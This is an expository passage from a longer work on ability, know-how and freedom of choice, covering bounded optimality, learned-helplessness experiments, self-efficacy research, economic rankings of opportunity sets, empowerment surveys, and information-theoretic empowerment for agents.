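1. A subprogram that would achieve the goal exists, and the program has room for it in memory.
2. Such a subprogram exists, and it follows from information in memory that it would work, by a proof the program can check.
3. The program's standard problem-solving procedure would find such a subprogram if it adopted the goal.

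A subprogram that prints the two factors satisfies the first condition. It also satisfies the second, because checking the answer takes only one multiplication. The third condition comes closest to what the program can actually do, but it has no time limit. Testing divisors would eventually find the factors, so the program can factor the number in this sense too. To conclude that it can't, we have to add a deadline, as effective ability does.

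### From the best act to the best program

If the program has ten seconds, what should it do? Printing the factors would be best, but advice to do so would be as useless to it as "dial the combination" is to Nadia. In the 1990s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard called bounded optimality, which evaluates programs instead of acts. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program that the machine can run would do better, on average, in the environments the machine will face:

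best program = the *l* that maximises V(*l*, M, E), among all programs *l* that machine M can run

Here V is the expected value of running the program *l* on M in the class of environments E. The time *l* spends computing counts against it, because the world keeps changing and deadlines pass while it computes.

Suppose the machine receives many different numbers and has ten seconds for each. It earns 1 point for the correct factors, 0.1 for printing "don't know" and nothing for a wrong or late answer. Say that 20% of the numbers have a factor it can find within nine seconds, and that the others would take years. We can compare three programs:

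- One that searches until it finds the factors earns 0.2 points per number on average.
- One that always prints "don't know" earns 0.1.
- One that searches for nine seconds and then prints "don't know" earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

The last program is the best of these because it makes the best use of what the machine can compute in the time available, even though it doesn't perform the best act for most numbers.

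The range of problems matters too. If the machine only ever received one number, its best program would store that number's factors and print them at once. Over a wide enough range of numbers, no program that fits in memory could store all the answers.

Bounded optimality still relies on an objective sense of "can". The machine can run the best program whether or not anyone has written it, just as Nadia can dial 402917 whether or not she knows it is the combination. The standard therefore suits a designer choosing what to build, or someone who wants an upper limit on what the hardware could achieve. To find out what an existing machine can do, we have to look at the program it is running.

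### Whether know-how is a belief

On the formal definition, Nadia knows how to open the safe only if the same strategy works in every situation she can't rule out. This depends on both the safe and her information. If she is certain that the combination is 555555 but is wrong, she will dial it confidently and the safe will stay shut, so her belief is not know-how. The existence of some number that would work is not enough either, since that is true for everyone who can reach the dials.

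Suppose instead that Nadia dreams of the number 402917 and is convinced it is the combination. By McCarthy and Hayes's test she knows the combination, because her idea of it matches the real one. Moore requires knowledge, and few people would say she knows the number from a dream. But she will dial it and the safe will open, so by the measure of effective ability she can open it. She is as much a threat to the safe's owner as someone who had read the number in a notebook.

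People can also have know-how without being able to state what they know. A retired clerk who dialled the combination every morning for 30 years may no longer be able to recite it, although she can still dial it. Moore doesn't count practical skills as knowledge. Someone might know everything about musical notation and fingering and still be unable to play the piano because she has never practised, and Moore treats what she lacks as something like a physical precondition. This keeps the theory simple, but it makes much of what we ordinarily call know-how a fact about the agent's body and training, which she may be wrong about.

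The formal definition rules out this kind of mistake, but only for an ideal reasoner. If one strategy works in all the situations Nadia can't tell apart, then she knows how in each of them, so she also knows that she knows how. A real agent could satisfy the definition without ever working out that it does. Wang and de Haan prove that even with a complete description of a situation, determining the truth of a statement about a group's know-how is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

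Nadia's beliefs about herself may also keep the safe shut. Trying every number would open it, but if she is convinced that she would lose her place or give up in the second week, she may never start. Her conviction doesn't change what the search would achieve if she carried it out.

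## Animals and people who stop trying when escape is possible

Nadia may leave the safe shut because she is convinced she would give up the search. In the 1960s, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania studied dogs that behaved similarly, staying on an electrified floor even though they could have ended the shock by jumping over a barrier.

### Dogs that could have jumped

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, compared three groups of eight dogs. They strapped the dogs in two groups into a hammock, with a panel on either side of the head, and gave each dog 64 electric shocks through the hind feet. Dogs in the escape group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. For the yoked group, pressing a panel had no effect, and each shock lasted as long as the escape group's average for that shock in the series, so the two groups received about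 the same amount of shock. The yoked dogs typically stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. The third group received no shocks at this stage.

The experimenters later put every dog into a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. The dogs that had received shocks were put in 24 hours after those shocks. On each of ten trials, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a current ran through the floor until the dog jumped across. A dog that jumped within the ten seconds avoided the shock. If it never jumped, the trial ended after a minute.

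| Group | Average number of trials without escape | Dogs that failed on at least 9 of 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No earlier shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

A week later Seligman and Maier tested the six yoked dogs again, and five of them failed on every trial.

Jumping worked equally well for all 24 dogs, so differences in opportunity can't explain why the yoked dogs did so much worse. Nor can the shocks themselves, because the escape group had received them too and did about as well as the dogs with no earlier shocks. The two shocked groups differed only in whether pressing the panel had worked. (The groups were small, and Seligman and Maier had dropped two dogs from the escape group for not learning to press. They tested one of these in the shuttle box anyway, and it escaped normally.)

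In a second experiment, nine dogs learned to escape in the shuttle box before receiving inescapable shocks in the hammock. During those shocks they pressed the panels more often than dogs without this experience, and they still escaped when they returned to the box. Another nine dogs first received shocks in the shuttle box that jumping didn't stop, and this didn't protect them. So the experience of control protected the dogs, rather than familiarity with the box.

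### What the yoked dogs might have learned

Seligman and Maier's explanation was that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference. Psychologists measure the difference an act makes by comparing two probabilities. For pressing the panel, the measure is:

ΔP = P(shock stops | press) − P(shock stops | no press)

Suppose a shock has a 0.1 chance of stopping in any second if the dog does nothing. If pressing raises this to 0.9, the difference, ΔP, is 0.8 and the dog has a lot of control. For a yoked dog, the chance is 0.1 whether or not it presses, so ΔP is 0. To learn that pressing makes no difference, the dog has to register what happens both when it presses and when it doesn't. The behaviourist theories of the time did not allow for that.

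The yoked dog learned something true about the hammock but wrongly expected the same in the shuttle box, where ΔP for jumping was high. Given that expectation, staying put was reasonable, because a jump that takes a little effort, worth −1, and makes no difference to the shock scores 1 less than staying.

The expectation was also hard to correct. Some yoked dogs jumped once or twice, which ended the shock, but then went back to sitting through it. Seligman and Maier suggested that the earlier learning kept the dogs from connecting the jump with the relief. By 1976, when Maier and Seligman published *Learned Helplessness*, the theory covered effects on motivation, learning and emotion.

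### Passivity as the unlearned response

In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021) summarises their new view that passivity is the default response to prolonged aversive events, and that animals have to learn that they have control.

*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) reviews the evidence, mostly from male rats. One rat can end shocks to its tail by turning a wheel, while its yoked partner receives the same shocks but can't end them. In both rats, the shocks excite neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem. These neurons release serotonin in other parts of the brain, which inhibits escape and increases fear. But if a rat has control, its prefrontal cortex detects this and reduces the neurons' activity.

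To test this account, researchers silenced or activated the prefrontal cortex with drugs during the first set of shocks, and later tested the rats in a shuttle box:

| Could the rat end the first shocks? | Prefrontal cortex during those shocks | Later escape |
|---|---|---|
| yes | normal | good |
| yes | silenced | poor |
| no | normal | poor |
| no | activated | good |

The rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex learned to turn the wheel as fast as other rats, but having control didn't protect them. Control didn't protect female rats either, although they turned the wheel as well as the males. The females relied on brain circuits for habits, which don't track whether an act makes a difference. When researchers shut down those circuits, the females used other circuits that do track this, and control then protected them.

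The new account also explains why the passivity usually lasts only two or three days, which is puzzling if its cause is a belief about what works. Inescapable shock makes the serotonin neurons oversensitive, and this wears off in a few days. (The five dogs that failed again after a week had received more shocks in the shuttle box in the meantime, and Seligman and Maier had suspected that this prolonged the effect.)

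If the revision is right, a passive rat may simply lack the belief that its acts work, rather than believe that they are useless. Leila's unawareness of the Georgian restaurant differs from Jane's doubt about the creek in a similar way. An observer who sees only that the rat stays put can't tell which state it is in.

Beliefs about control may still matter on the new account, because detecting control protects the animal. The protection can last, as male rats that could end their shocks in adolescence coped better with inescapable shocks 56 days later. Baratta and colleagues suggest that experience of control changes how the prefrontal cortex responds to later stress. But the drug experiments don't show that a false belief in control would protect a rat, because a drug that activates the prefrontal cortex might reduce brainstem activity directly, without giving the rat any belief.

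### People with and without control

Human experiments offer more support for the original theory, because researchers can tell people what to expect. Hiroto (1974) found that people were worse at escaping a noise if they had earlier been unable to stop one, and also if they had been told the task was a matter of chance. The instruction affected only their beliefs. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that the effect isn't limited to noise, since both inescapable noise and unsolvable problems led people to fail later at escaping and at solving anagrams.

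Other results in humans fit the revision. In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli* (2021), participants tried less often to avoid an unpleasant sound after repeatedly hearing sounds they couldn't control. They recovered when they had control in a new setting, and those who recovered most had stronger activity in part of the prefrontal cortex.

*Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions* (Meier, Meine and colleagues, 2025) measured actual and perceived control separately in 168 healthy young adults. Of these, 130 received bursts of noise and mild electric shocks. After several seconds a shape appeared on a screen, and they had three quarters of a second to press one of three keys. For 50 of them, pressing the right key for that shape ended the noise and shocks, and they had to learn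 by trial and error which key went with which shape. For the other 80, the keys did nothing, although these participants had been told otherwise. The remaining 38 participants did the task without noise or shocks.

The participants rated their control five times. Meier and colleagues used these ratings to sort the 130 people into three classes:

| Perceived control | Had control | Had no control |
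|---|---|---|
| Low throughout | 8 | 42 |
| Rising | 21 | 7 |
| Medium throughout | 21 | 31 |

Of the 80 people without control, 38 thought they had some. People in the low class felt more helpless than the others, even after the researchers adjusted for whether they actually had control. Their depressed mood also rose more than that of the medium class. Actual control reduced feelings of helplessness but had no clear effect on depressed mood.

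This doesn't prove that perceived control improves people's mood, because Meier and colleagues couldn't assign it at random. People in the low class also endured the noise and shocks for about a quarter of a second longer per trial than people in the medium class. These results concern how people felt, not whether they tried to escape.

The eight people who had control but perceived little of it may not have been badly mistaken. They pressed the right key on only 26% of trials, compared with 54% and 63% for the people with control in the other two classes. Pressing it was an objective option on every trial, as dialling 402917 was for Nadia, but they hadn't worked out which key it was. Their low ratings understated what the keys could do but roughly matched their own effective ability.

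### Doubting the act and doubting its effect

A dog might stay in its compartment because it doubts that it can clear the barrier, or because it doubts that crossing would stop the shock. In 1977 the psychologist Albert Bandura distinguished self-efficacy, a person's belief about whether she can carry out an act, from an outcome expectation, her belief about what the act would lead to. The original theory of helplessness was about outcome expectations.

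A simple formula shows how the two combine:

value of trying = P(I manage it, if I try) × P(it works, if I manage it) × benefit − cost of trying

If one person puts these probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1, and another puts them at 0.1 and 0.9, both think they have a 9% chance of getting the benefit. Both may give up, but evidence that the act works would help only the first person, and practice would help only the second.

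Bandura measured self-efficacy for particular tasks, typically by asking people to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they could manage each level of difficulty. Other researchers use general questionnaires, such as the General Self-Efficacy Scale, which has ten statements and gives a score from 10 to 40. Meier and colleagues used this scale, and average scores in the three classes ranged only from 30.6 to 31.0, so general confidence did not explain why some people perceived more control than others.

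Confident people tend to perform better. In 1998 Alexander Stajkovic and Fred Luthans combined 114 studies of work-related tasks and found an average correlation of 0.38 between self-efficacy and performance. But people who are good at something usually know it, so skill could produce this correlation even if confidence had no effect.

Researchers follow the same people over several attempts to separate the effect of confidence on performance from the effect of performance on confidence. In 2002, Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues had students play a logic game repeatedly and found that they tended to make more errors after feeling more confident. One explanation is that people who feel sure of themselves take less care. Traci Sitzmann and Gillian Yeo combined many such studies in 2013 and found that past performance affected self-efficacy, or confidence in one's ability, more strongly and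 consistently than self-efficacy affected later performance.

Researchers can also try to raise people's self-efficacy and see what changes. Meier and colleagues told 40 of their participants, falsely, that they were among the best 10% at coping with negative events, and asked them to describe three difficult situations they had handled well. This didn't raise their self-efficacy, so the experiment couldn't test the effects of higher self-efficacy. Longer programmes have been more successful at raising it, for example in patients with heart disease.

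These findings mostly concern how well people do once they have started, so they are less informative about Nadia, who may never start. Someone who has to play a logic game can learn from each round that she is better than she thought, but Nadia will learn nothing about her patience if she never touches the dials.

### Control that isn't there

People also make the opposite mistake and see control where there is none, which the psychologist Ellen Langer called the illusion of control. In one of her experiments, published in 1975, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, and some chose their ticket while others were given one. When an experimenter later asked what they would sell it for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, even though choosing a ticket did not improve its chance of winning.

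A high price doesn't necessarily show that someone expects to win, though. She might be attached to a ticket she picked herself, or expect to regret selling it. Antonio Filippin and Paolo Crosetto tested the illusion of control more directly in *Click'n'Roll* (2016). They let some participants choose their lottery or decide when the draw took place, paid them real money, and asked how likely they thought they were to win. They found no evidence of the illusion in either the choices or the stated beliefs.

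The illusion of control may be more common when people have to work out for themselves whether an act has any effect. In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to judge how much control a button gave them over a green light. When the light came on 75% of the time whether or not they pressed, students who weren't depressed thought they had considerable control. Depressed students were more accurate, which led to the idea that depression makes people more realistic. A 2022 replication by Amelia Dev and colleagues did not find this difference.

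### How people estimate control

In *Stress-Sensitive Inference of Task Controllability*, Romain Ligneul and colleagues (2022) studied how people work out whether they have control. Participants explored an environment and predicted what would come next, which depended on their actions only in some periods. Their choices fitted a model with two sets of predictions. The "actor" predictions are based on the current situation and the person's own action, while the "spectator" predictions are based on the situation alone. In the model, a person concludes that she has control if the actor predictions are more accurate.

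After inescapable shocks, people gave lower estimates of their control and relied more on the spectator. This supports part of the original theory, at least for people, because experience without control made them think they had less control in a later task.

People also seem to want control for its own sake. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, proposes measuring it by how much the results of a person's available acts differ. If T₁ and T₂ are the probabilities of each outcome o under two acts, and T\* is the average of the two, this "instrumental divergence" is:

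ID = ½ Σ T₁(o) log(T₁(o)/T\*(o)) + ½ Σ T₂(o) log(T₂(o)/T\*(o))

If jumping the barrier always stops the shock and staying never does, T\* is ½ for each outcome, and the divergence, using base-2 logarithms, is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit. For a yoked dog in the hammock, pressing and not pressing lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so the divergence is 0.

The measure ignores how much the person values each outcome because, Liljeholm argues, what people want keeps changing. If you are equally hungry and thirsty, you might not care whether you get food or water now, but after a large meal you will want to be able to choose water. Norton and Liljeholm had people choose between gambling environments and found that differences in expected payout did not fully explain what they chose. A model that treated divergence as a reward in itself fit their choices better.

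### How much agency the passive dog has

Knowing a dog's past is more useful than knowing about the barrier for predicting whether the dog will jump. All 24 dogs had the same barrier, so an observer could not have predicted from their objective options that six of the yoked dogs would hardly ever escape. The observer could use the dogs' pasts without deciding between the two theories of helplessness, since both predict that dogs without earlier control will do worse. But to predict what would happen if a dog did jump, the observer would need to know about the barrier and the floor on the other side.

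The passive dogs did not necessarily have less agency. By Liljeholm's measure, each had the same 1 bit as the dogs that escaped, because the measure depends on what jumping would do, not on whether the dog expects it to work. Liljeholm thinks agency also involves beliefs about which acts achieve which ends, but that these beliefs must be connected to the causal facts. A passive dog's expectation, if it has one, is no longer connected to those facts.

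The revised theory makes it less certain that the passive dogs could jump. On the original theory, a dog that came to expect relief from jumping would jump, so jumping was an objective option in Schwarz's sense. But if serotonin blocks escape whatever the animal believes and wants, a passive dog may be more like a person whose phobia prevents her from deciding to swim. Some evidence favours the view that jumping was an option. A few of the yoked dogs occasionally jumped, and in 1968 Seligman, Maier and James Geer reported that passive dogs began to escape by themselves after the experimenters repeatedly pulled them across the barrier on a leash. This shows that the dogs could regain the ability to escape, though not that they had it throughout.

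Effective ability doesn't settle the question, because it assumes that the agent is pursuing the goal, and the passive dogs had stopped. Such a dog would probably end the shock at once if it tried to cross, but if we assume only that it wants the shock to stop, it would usually achieve nothing.

If someone raised the barrier to the ceiling, a dog that never jumps would behave as before and its expectations would stay the same, but no one could pull it across on a leash any more, and nothing it learned would get it out.

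## Counting a person's opportunities in economics

Rosa can afford one jar from a shelf with ten kinds of spread. She has tried three of them and knows only that the other seven are there. If the shopkeeper removed those seven, she would probably still buy the same jar, just as a passive dog would stay put if someone raised the barrier to the ceiling. Economists who measure freedom of choice want a rule that accounts for this loss of options. They call the set of things a person could choose her opportunity set, or menu, and rank menus by how much freedom each offers.

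### Three axioms that lead to counting

*On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proposes three axioms for ranking menus by how much freedom of choice they offer. A ≿ B means that menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B, A ≻ B that it offers more, and A ~ B that they offer the same amount. A ∪ {z} is menu A with a new item z added.

1. Menus with only one item offer no choice, so they are all equal: {x} ~ {y}.
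2. Two different items offer more freedom than one of them alone: {x, y} ≻ {x}.
3. Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change how they compare: A ≿ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≿ B ∪ {z}.

The ranking must also be transitive, so if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. Pattanaik and Xu prove that only one ranking meets these conditions:

A ≿ B if and only if A has at least as many items as B

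To see why, start with {jam} ~ {honey}, which follows from the first axiom. Adding marmalade to both gives {jam, marmalade} ~ {honey, marmalade} by the third axiom, and we can keep adding the same items to both sides without breaking the tie. So exchanging one item on a menu for a new one never changes the menu's rank. We can turn any menu into any other of the same size by exchanging items one at a time, so all menus of the same size tie.

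The second axiom ranks {jam, honey} above {jam}. Adding the same further items to both menus preserves this ranking, so an extra item always improves a menu. A larger menu therefore ranks above a smaller one. If we take only as many items from the larger menu as the smaller one has, the two tie, and adding back the remaining items ranks the larger menu higher.

On this ranking, Rosa loses a lot of freedom if the shopkeeper removes the seven unknown jars. Her shelf also ranks equal to every other shelf of ten jars, including one where she has tried every jar.

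### Red cars, blue cars and mouldy jam

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the counting principle naive. In their best-known example, one person can travel only by train and another only by red car, so neither has any choice. If a blue car then becomes available to both, the third axiom implies that they still have equal freedom, even though the first can choose between a train and a car and the second can choose only the colour of the car.

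*Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan, 2012) summarises a correction to simple counting that was proposed in 2000. The method sorts the items into as few groups as possible, with all the items in each group similar to one another, and then counts the groups. If Rosa's shelf holds six strawberry jams, three honeys and a peanut butter, it scores 3 instead of 10. Someone still has to decide what counts as similar. A jam maker might find the six jams very different, while Rosa might see no difference between any of the jars she hasn't tried.

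Sen objected to the first axiom. Suppose you want to walk home from the office. You have no choice whether your only option is to walk or to hop on one leg, but Sen thought it absurd to say that you have as much effective freedom when you can only hop.

Peter Jones and the economist Robert Sugden had tried in 1982 to exclude trivial items by asking what reasonable people might want. On their proposal, a new item adds freedom if some reasonable person would like it better than everything already on the menu, and otherwise adds nothing. They found that this conflicts with the first axiom. Suppose every reasonable person prefers honey to mouldy jam:

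- Adding honey to a menu of mouldy jam adds freedom, so {honey, mouldy jam} ≻ {mouldy jam}.
- Neither item alone offers a choice, so {mouldy jam} ~ {honey}.
- Adding mouldy jam to a menu of honey adds nothing, so {honey} ~ {honey, mouldy jam}.

Together these imply that the menu with both items offers more freedom than itself. To avoid the contradiction, we have to give up one of the principles, for example by agreeing with Sen that some single-item menus are better than others.

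### Whether an unknown jar adds freedom

None of these rules depends on what Rosa knows. Arlegi and Dimitrov (2005), in *On freedom, lack of information and the preference for easy choices*, take the chooser's knowledge into account by dividing each menu into known and unknown items. An item is known if the chooser has the information she needs to compare it with others. For example, a job candidate is unknown to an employer who knows nothing about his skills, even if she knows all about his private life.

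Arlegi and Dimitrov suggest that unknown items may add nothing to a menu, or may make it worse by complicating the choice. The table compares Rosa's shelf with that of a corner shop that sells only two spreads, both of which she knows:

| Rule | Rosa's shelf (3 known, 7 unknown) | Corner shop (2 known) | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every item | 10 | 2 | Rosa's shelf |
| Count known items | 3 | 2 | Rosa's shelf |
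| Most known items; fewer unknown breaks ties | 3 known | 2 known | Rosa's shelf |
| Fewest unknown items; more known breaks ties | 7 unknown | 0 unknown | corner shop |
| Known items minus unknown items | 3 − 7 = −4 | 2 − 0 = 2 | corner shop |

By the last rule, Rosa gains two points whenever she learns enough about a jar, because the jar moves from the unknown items to the known ones. But the last two rules rank an empty shelf above hers, since an empty shelf has no unknown items and scores 0. That is hard to accept as a measure of her freedom, though it may describe how a tired shopper feels. Both rules also assume that she has noticed the unknown jars, because a jar she isn't aware of can't complicate her choice.

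Other economists continue to measure freedom by the facts alone. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) extends the idea of a menu to situations where several people's choices determine the result. A person's menu is the set of outcomes she could bring about by reporting different preferences, given what everyone else reports. In a majority vote among five people, a voter has the menu {Yes, No} if the other four are split two to two. If they are split three to one, the result is fixed and her menu has only one item. In a secret ballot, she can't tell which menu she has.

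### Ignorance and unfreedom

Philosophers disagree about whether ignorance makes a person less free. Ian Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) was the first book-length study of how to measure a person's overall freedom. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), Carter explains that liberals treat freedom as a standard of its own, so they need a way to measure it that doesn't reduce it to something else, such as wellbeing. Carter measures it as a proportion, where F is the extent of what a person is free to do and U is the extent of what other people prevent her from doing:

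overall freedom = F / (F + U)

On this view, ignorance limits freedom only if other people are responsible for it. Rosa would be less free if the shopkeeper falsely told her that the seven jars were empty display models, but she is as free as an expert if she just hasn't read the labels.

Garnett (2007), in *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, argues against this with the example of a prisoner whose cell has a combination lock. Like Nadia at her safe, he can enter the right code but doesn't know what it is. Intuitively, he isn't free to open the lock. But Carter holds that redescribing an act doesn't create a new freedom, and here entering the right code is the same act as opening the lock. So on Carter's view, either the prisoner is free to open the lock, and his captors have failed to lock him up, or he isn't free to press those keys, although nobody is stopping him.

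Carter could reply that the prisoner is free to press the keys but not to open the lock. He treats some effects of an act as separate actions, but only if they are foreseeable. The lock's opening is arguably an effect of pressing the keys, and the prisoner can't foresee that this code will work. Garnett objects that this restriction is ad hoc. It is unclear why ignorance of an act's effects should limit freedom if ignorance in general doesn't.

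Garnett prefers to test liberty the way ability is traditionally tested, by asking whether a person would do the thing if she tried. Ignorance and clumsiness then limit liberty whatever their cause. Garnett argues that this test makes it possible to count liberties. Someone who can raise her arm can raise it by 20 centimetres, or 20.1, or 20.01, so she seems to have infinitely many liberties. Carter avoids this by dividing space and time into small units, but can't justify any particular size. Garnett's account supplies a size, since nobody can raise her arm by exactly 20.01 centimetres on purpose. We count the most specific acts a person can deliberately perform, so a marksman has more liberties than a beginner with the same rifle.

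This account is close to effective ability. Under it, Rosa is at liberty to buy any of the ten jars, because if she tried to buy, for example, the third from the left, she would succeed. But if the jar she would enjoy most is among the seven, she is not at liberty to buy the jar she would enjoy most, because if she tried to, she would succeed only by luck.

A third position is that ignorance leaves Rosa's freedom intact but makes it less useful to her. John Rawls took this view in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which treats poverty and ignorance as reducing the worth of a person's liberty rather than the liberty itself. Rawls and Garnett could both recommend better labels, but an inspector following Rawls would record ten options and, separately, how well Rosa can use them. Garnett would combine both in a single measure, so a low score wouldn't show whether Rosa needed more jars or more information.

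Treating every option as either available or unavailable may also be a mistake. Côté (2020), in *Weakness of will and the measurement of freedom*, argues that availability comes in degrees, because a lack of willpower can make an option much harder to pursue without ruling it out. If we extended this to ignorance and gave each known jar an availability of 1 and each unknown jar 0.2, Rosa's shelf would score 3 + 7 × 0.2 = 4.4. This score depends heavily on the 0.2, which I chose only for illustration.

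### More opportunity, whatever she wants

Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. Sugden's *The Community of Advantage* (2018) abandons this standard because experiments show that preferences change with the setting. If Rosa buys whichever of jam or honey is at eye level, there may be no fact about which she really prefers. Sugden's opportunity criterion instead treats having more opportunity as in Rosa's interest, because it lets her satisfy whatever preference she turns out to have.

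Unlike Pattanaik and Xu's ranking, this criterion doesn't require counting. It implies that adding a jar to Rosa's shelf is good for her, but not that ten jars in one shop are better than nine different jars in another. Sugden defines an opportunity as something a person has the power to bring about if she chooses. By this definition, all ten jars are opportunities for Rosa, and an eleventh that she knew nothing about would be one too.

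Sugden also assumes that people identify with their past, present and future actions. If Rosa buys honey on Monday and wishes on Tuesday that she had bought jam, she still regards Monday's choice as her own. Having more options over her lifetime is then good for her even if her choices are inconsistent.

### Who controls the choice

The economists Malte Dold, Mario Rizzo and Paul Lewis object that people care about how they come to choose as well as what they can choose. They draw on Sen's distinction between two aspects of freedom. The opportunity aspect is a person's real chance of achieving what she values. The process aspect is whether she controls the choice herself, without others interfering.

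In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen illustrates the difference with Kim, who decides to spend Sunday at home. If thugs then order Kim to stay indoors, he is still where he wanted to be, but he no longer controls whether he stays. People can also value taking part for its own sake. For example, someone may want to speak for herself at a meeting even if a colleague would put her case better.

In *The limits of opportunity-only*, Dold and Rizzo (2021) argue that a longer menu can weaken a person's sense of being in charge. One reason is the decoy effect. Suppose Rosa is choosing between a large jar of honey for £5 and a small one for £3. If the shop adds a slightly smaller version of the large jar for £5.50, the £5 jar looks like a bargain and she may switch to it, although the two original jars haven't changed. Dold and Rizzo describe four menus, each containing the next, and suggest that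 someone who values her sense of agency could reasonably rank the smallest above the largest.

Sugden replies that ordinary human psychology does not threaten a person's autonomy by governing her choices, and asks, "What else could govern them?" He also thinks that shops develop conventions that keep choices manageable, and Dold and Rizzo agree that too much choice may often not be a serious problem. The evidence is mixed. In a 2000 experiment, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper found that 30% of shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams later bought one, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a display of 24. But when Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments in 2010, the average effect of a larger selection was close to zero.

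The critics also have an argument that doesn't depend on shoppers being overwhelmed. *The Community of Advantage* treats agency as a person's own sense of controlling her actions. *Taking psychology seriously* (2022) argues that opportunities alone don't produce this sense, because people also need skills such as imagining what they could do with an option and judging how it fits their goals. On this view, teaching Rosa to read a label may increase her agency more than offering her an eleventh jar would.

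### Feeling in control without real options

If agency is a feeling, someone with very few options can have a lot of it. Dold and Rizzo discuss the "happy slave", who feels that his choices are his own although oppression or manipulation has shaped what he wants. They accept that he may lack agency in an objective sense. But they are measuring welfare, which they take to be subjective, so they are willing to count only how he feels.

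This position is consistent about welfare but less convincing about freedom. Basteck and Lojkine point out that the slave of a benevolent master can enjoy high welfare without any power. If the master freed him and he felt no different, a measure of felt agency would stay the same, while any count of his options would rise.

Counting options doesn't detect every kind of oppression, though. Christman, in *Liberalism and Positive Freedom*, describes a woman who has many opportunities but shuns them and stays with an oppressive husband from the culture she grew up in. She may feel that staying is her own choice. If something is wrong, it is how her desires were formed. Garnett (2017), in *Agency and Inner Freedom*, likewise includes brainwashing among the ways something within a person can make her unfree.

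Sen replies by asking whether people have had the chance to question the norms they grew up with. He had long warned that people in lasting deprivation adapt their desires to what seems possible, so their contentment is poor evidence that they are doing well. The process aspect of freedom therefore includes the ability to examine and revise one's preferences. This is partly a matter of fact, since an outsider can find out whether the woman went to school, met people who live differently, or could safely disagree with her husband.

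The danger is that outsiders will dismiss any choice they dislike as a product of conditioning. Carter says in *Grounding Equal Freedom* that he distrusts paternalism and theories that equate freedom with self-mastery. On his approach, we should ask what other people would prevent the woman from doing, for instance whether her husband would stop her if she tried to leave. If nobody would, she is free to go, whatever we think of her reasons for staying. We can also respect her decision under Sen's test if we check only whether she could reconsider, not what she would conclude.

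### Asking about feelings and asking about land

Development researchers who survey women's agency usually ask about both feelings and circumstances. In 2013 Sabina Alkire and colleagues published the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, and in 2019 Hazel Malapit and colleagues published a version for evaluating development projects, with 12 equally weighted indicators. Four cover a woman's attitudes and relationships, including her self-efficacy and whether she feels her decisions about income are her own. Six cover matters such as owning land, using financial services and taking part in farming decisions, and two cover group membership.

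A woman counts as empowered if she reaches the required standard on at least nine of the twelve indicators. Confidence and good relationships account for only four, so they aren't enough on their own, but a woman with low self-efficacy and little sense of autonomy still qualifies if she meets the other ten.

The original index measures felt autonomy by asking people why they act as they do. They rate three reasons from 1 (never true) to 4 (always true): that they would get into trouble otherwise, that they want to avoid others' disapproval, and that they think it is the right thing to do. The score runs from −9 to 9:

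autonomy = 3 × own values − 1 × disapproval − 2 × trouble

Suppose two women both report that they decide which crops to plant. One rates her own values 4, disapproval 2 and trouble 1, so she scores 3×4 − 2 − 2×1 = 8. The other rates them 2, 3 and 4, so she scores 3×2 − 3 − 2×4 = −5. They would score the same on a survey that measured only who decides.

In *Context and Measurement* (2018), Greg Seymour and Amber Peterman used data from Bangladesh and Ghana to examine whether people who reported making decisions, alone or jointly, also felt more autonomous. The relationship varied with the country, the respondent's sex and the kind of decision, so we can't reliably infer who feels in control from who makes the decisions.

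Both kinds of answer still come from the respondent, who may be wrong about her circumstances. A woman may report that she and her husband own their field together, then learn when she applies for a loan that only his name is on the deed.

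## An agent in a T-shaped maze, measured in bits

A survey records only what the woman believes about her field, and someone has to check the deed to find out whether she is right. With an artificial agent in a simulated world, a researcher can often read both the agent's beliefs and the facts from the program. The researcher can then calculate the agent's empowerment, the usual measure of its options, from each and compare the results.

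### Actions as messages

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv use information theory to measure how much control an agent has. They treat its actions as messages sent through the world to its own sensors. The more one can infer from a later sensor reading about what the agent did, the more control the agent has.

Suppose a robot has two buttons. The left one lights a red lamp and the right one lights a green lamp, and the robot can see both lamps. *Mutual information* is the average number of bits you learn about one thing by observing another. If the robot presses each button half the time, the lit lamp shows which of two equally likely buttons it pressed, so the mutual information between button and lamp is 1 bit. If both buttons light the red lamp, seeing it doesn't help identify the button, so the mutual information is 0.

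The mutual information would also be 0 if the lamps worked but the robot always pressed the left button, because there would be nothing left to find out. To measure what an agent could do, whatever it actually does, Klyubin and colleagues use the *channel capacity*. This is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing between the actions would give:

empowerment = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) × p(s | a) × log₂[p(s | a) / p(s)], summed over all actions a and sensor readings s

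Here p(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, p(s | a) is the probability of reading s after that action, and p(s) is the overall probability of s. With two working lamps, the robot's empowerment is 1 bit even if it never touches the right-hand button. If each button lights the wrong lamp 10% of the time, its empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits, and if this happens half the time, it falls to 0.

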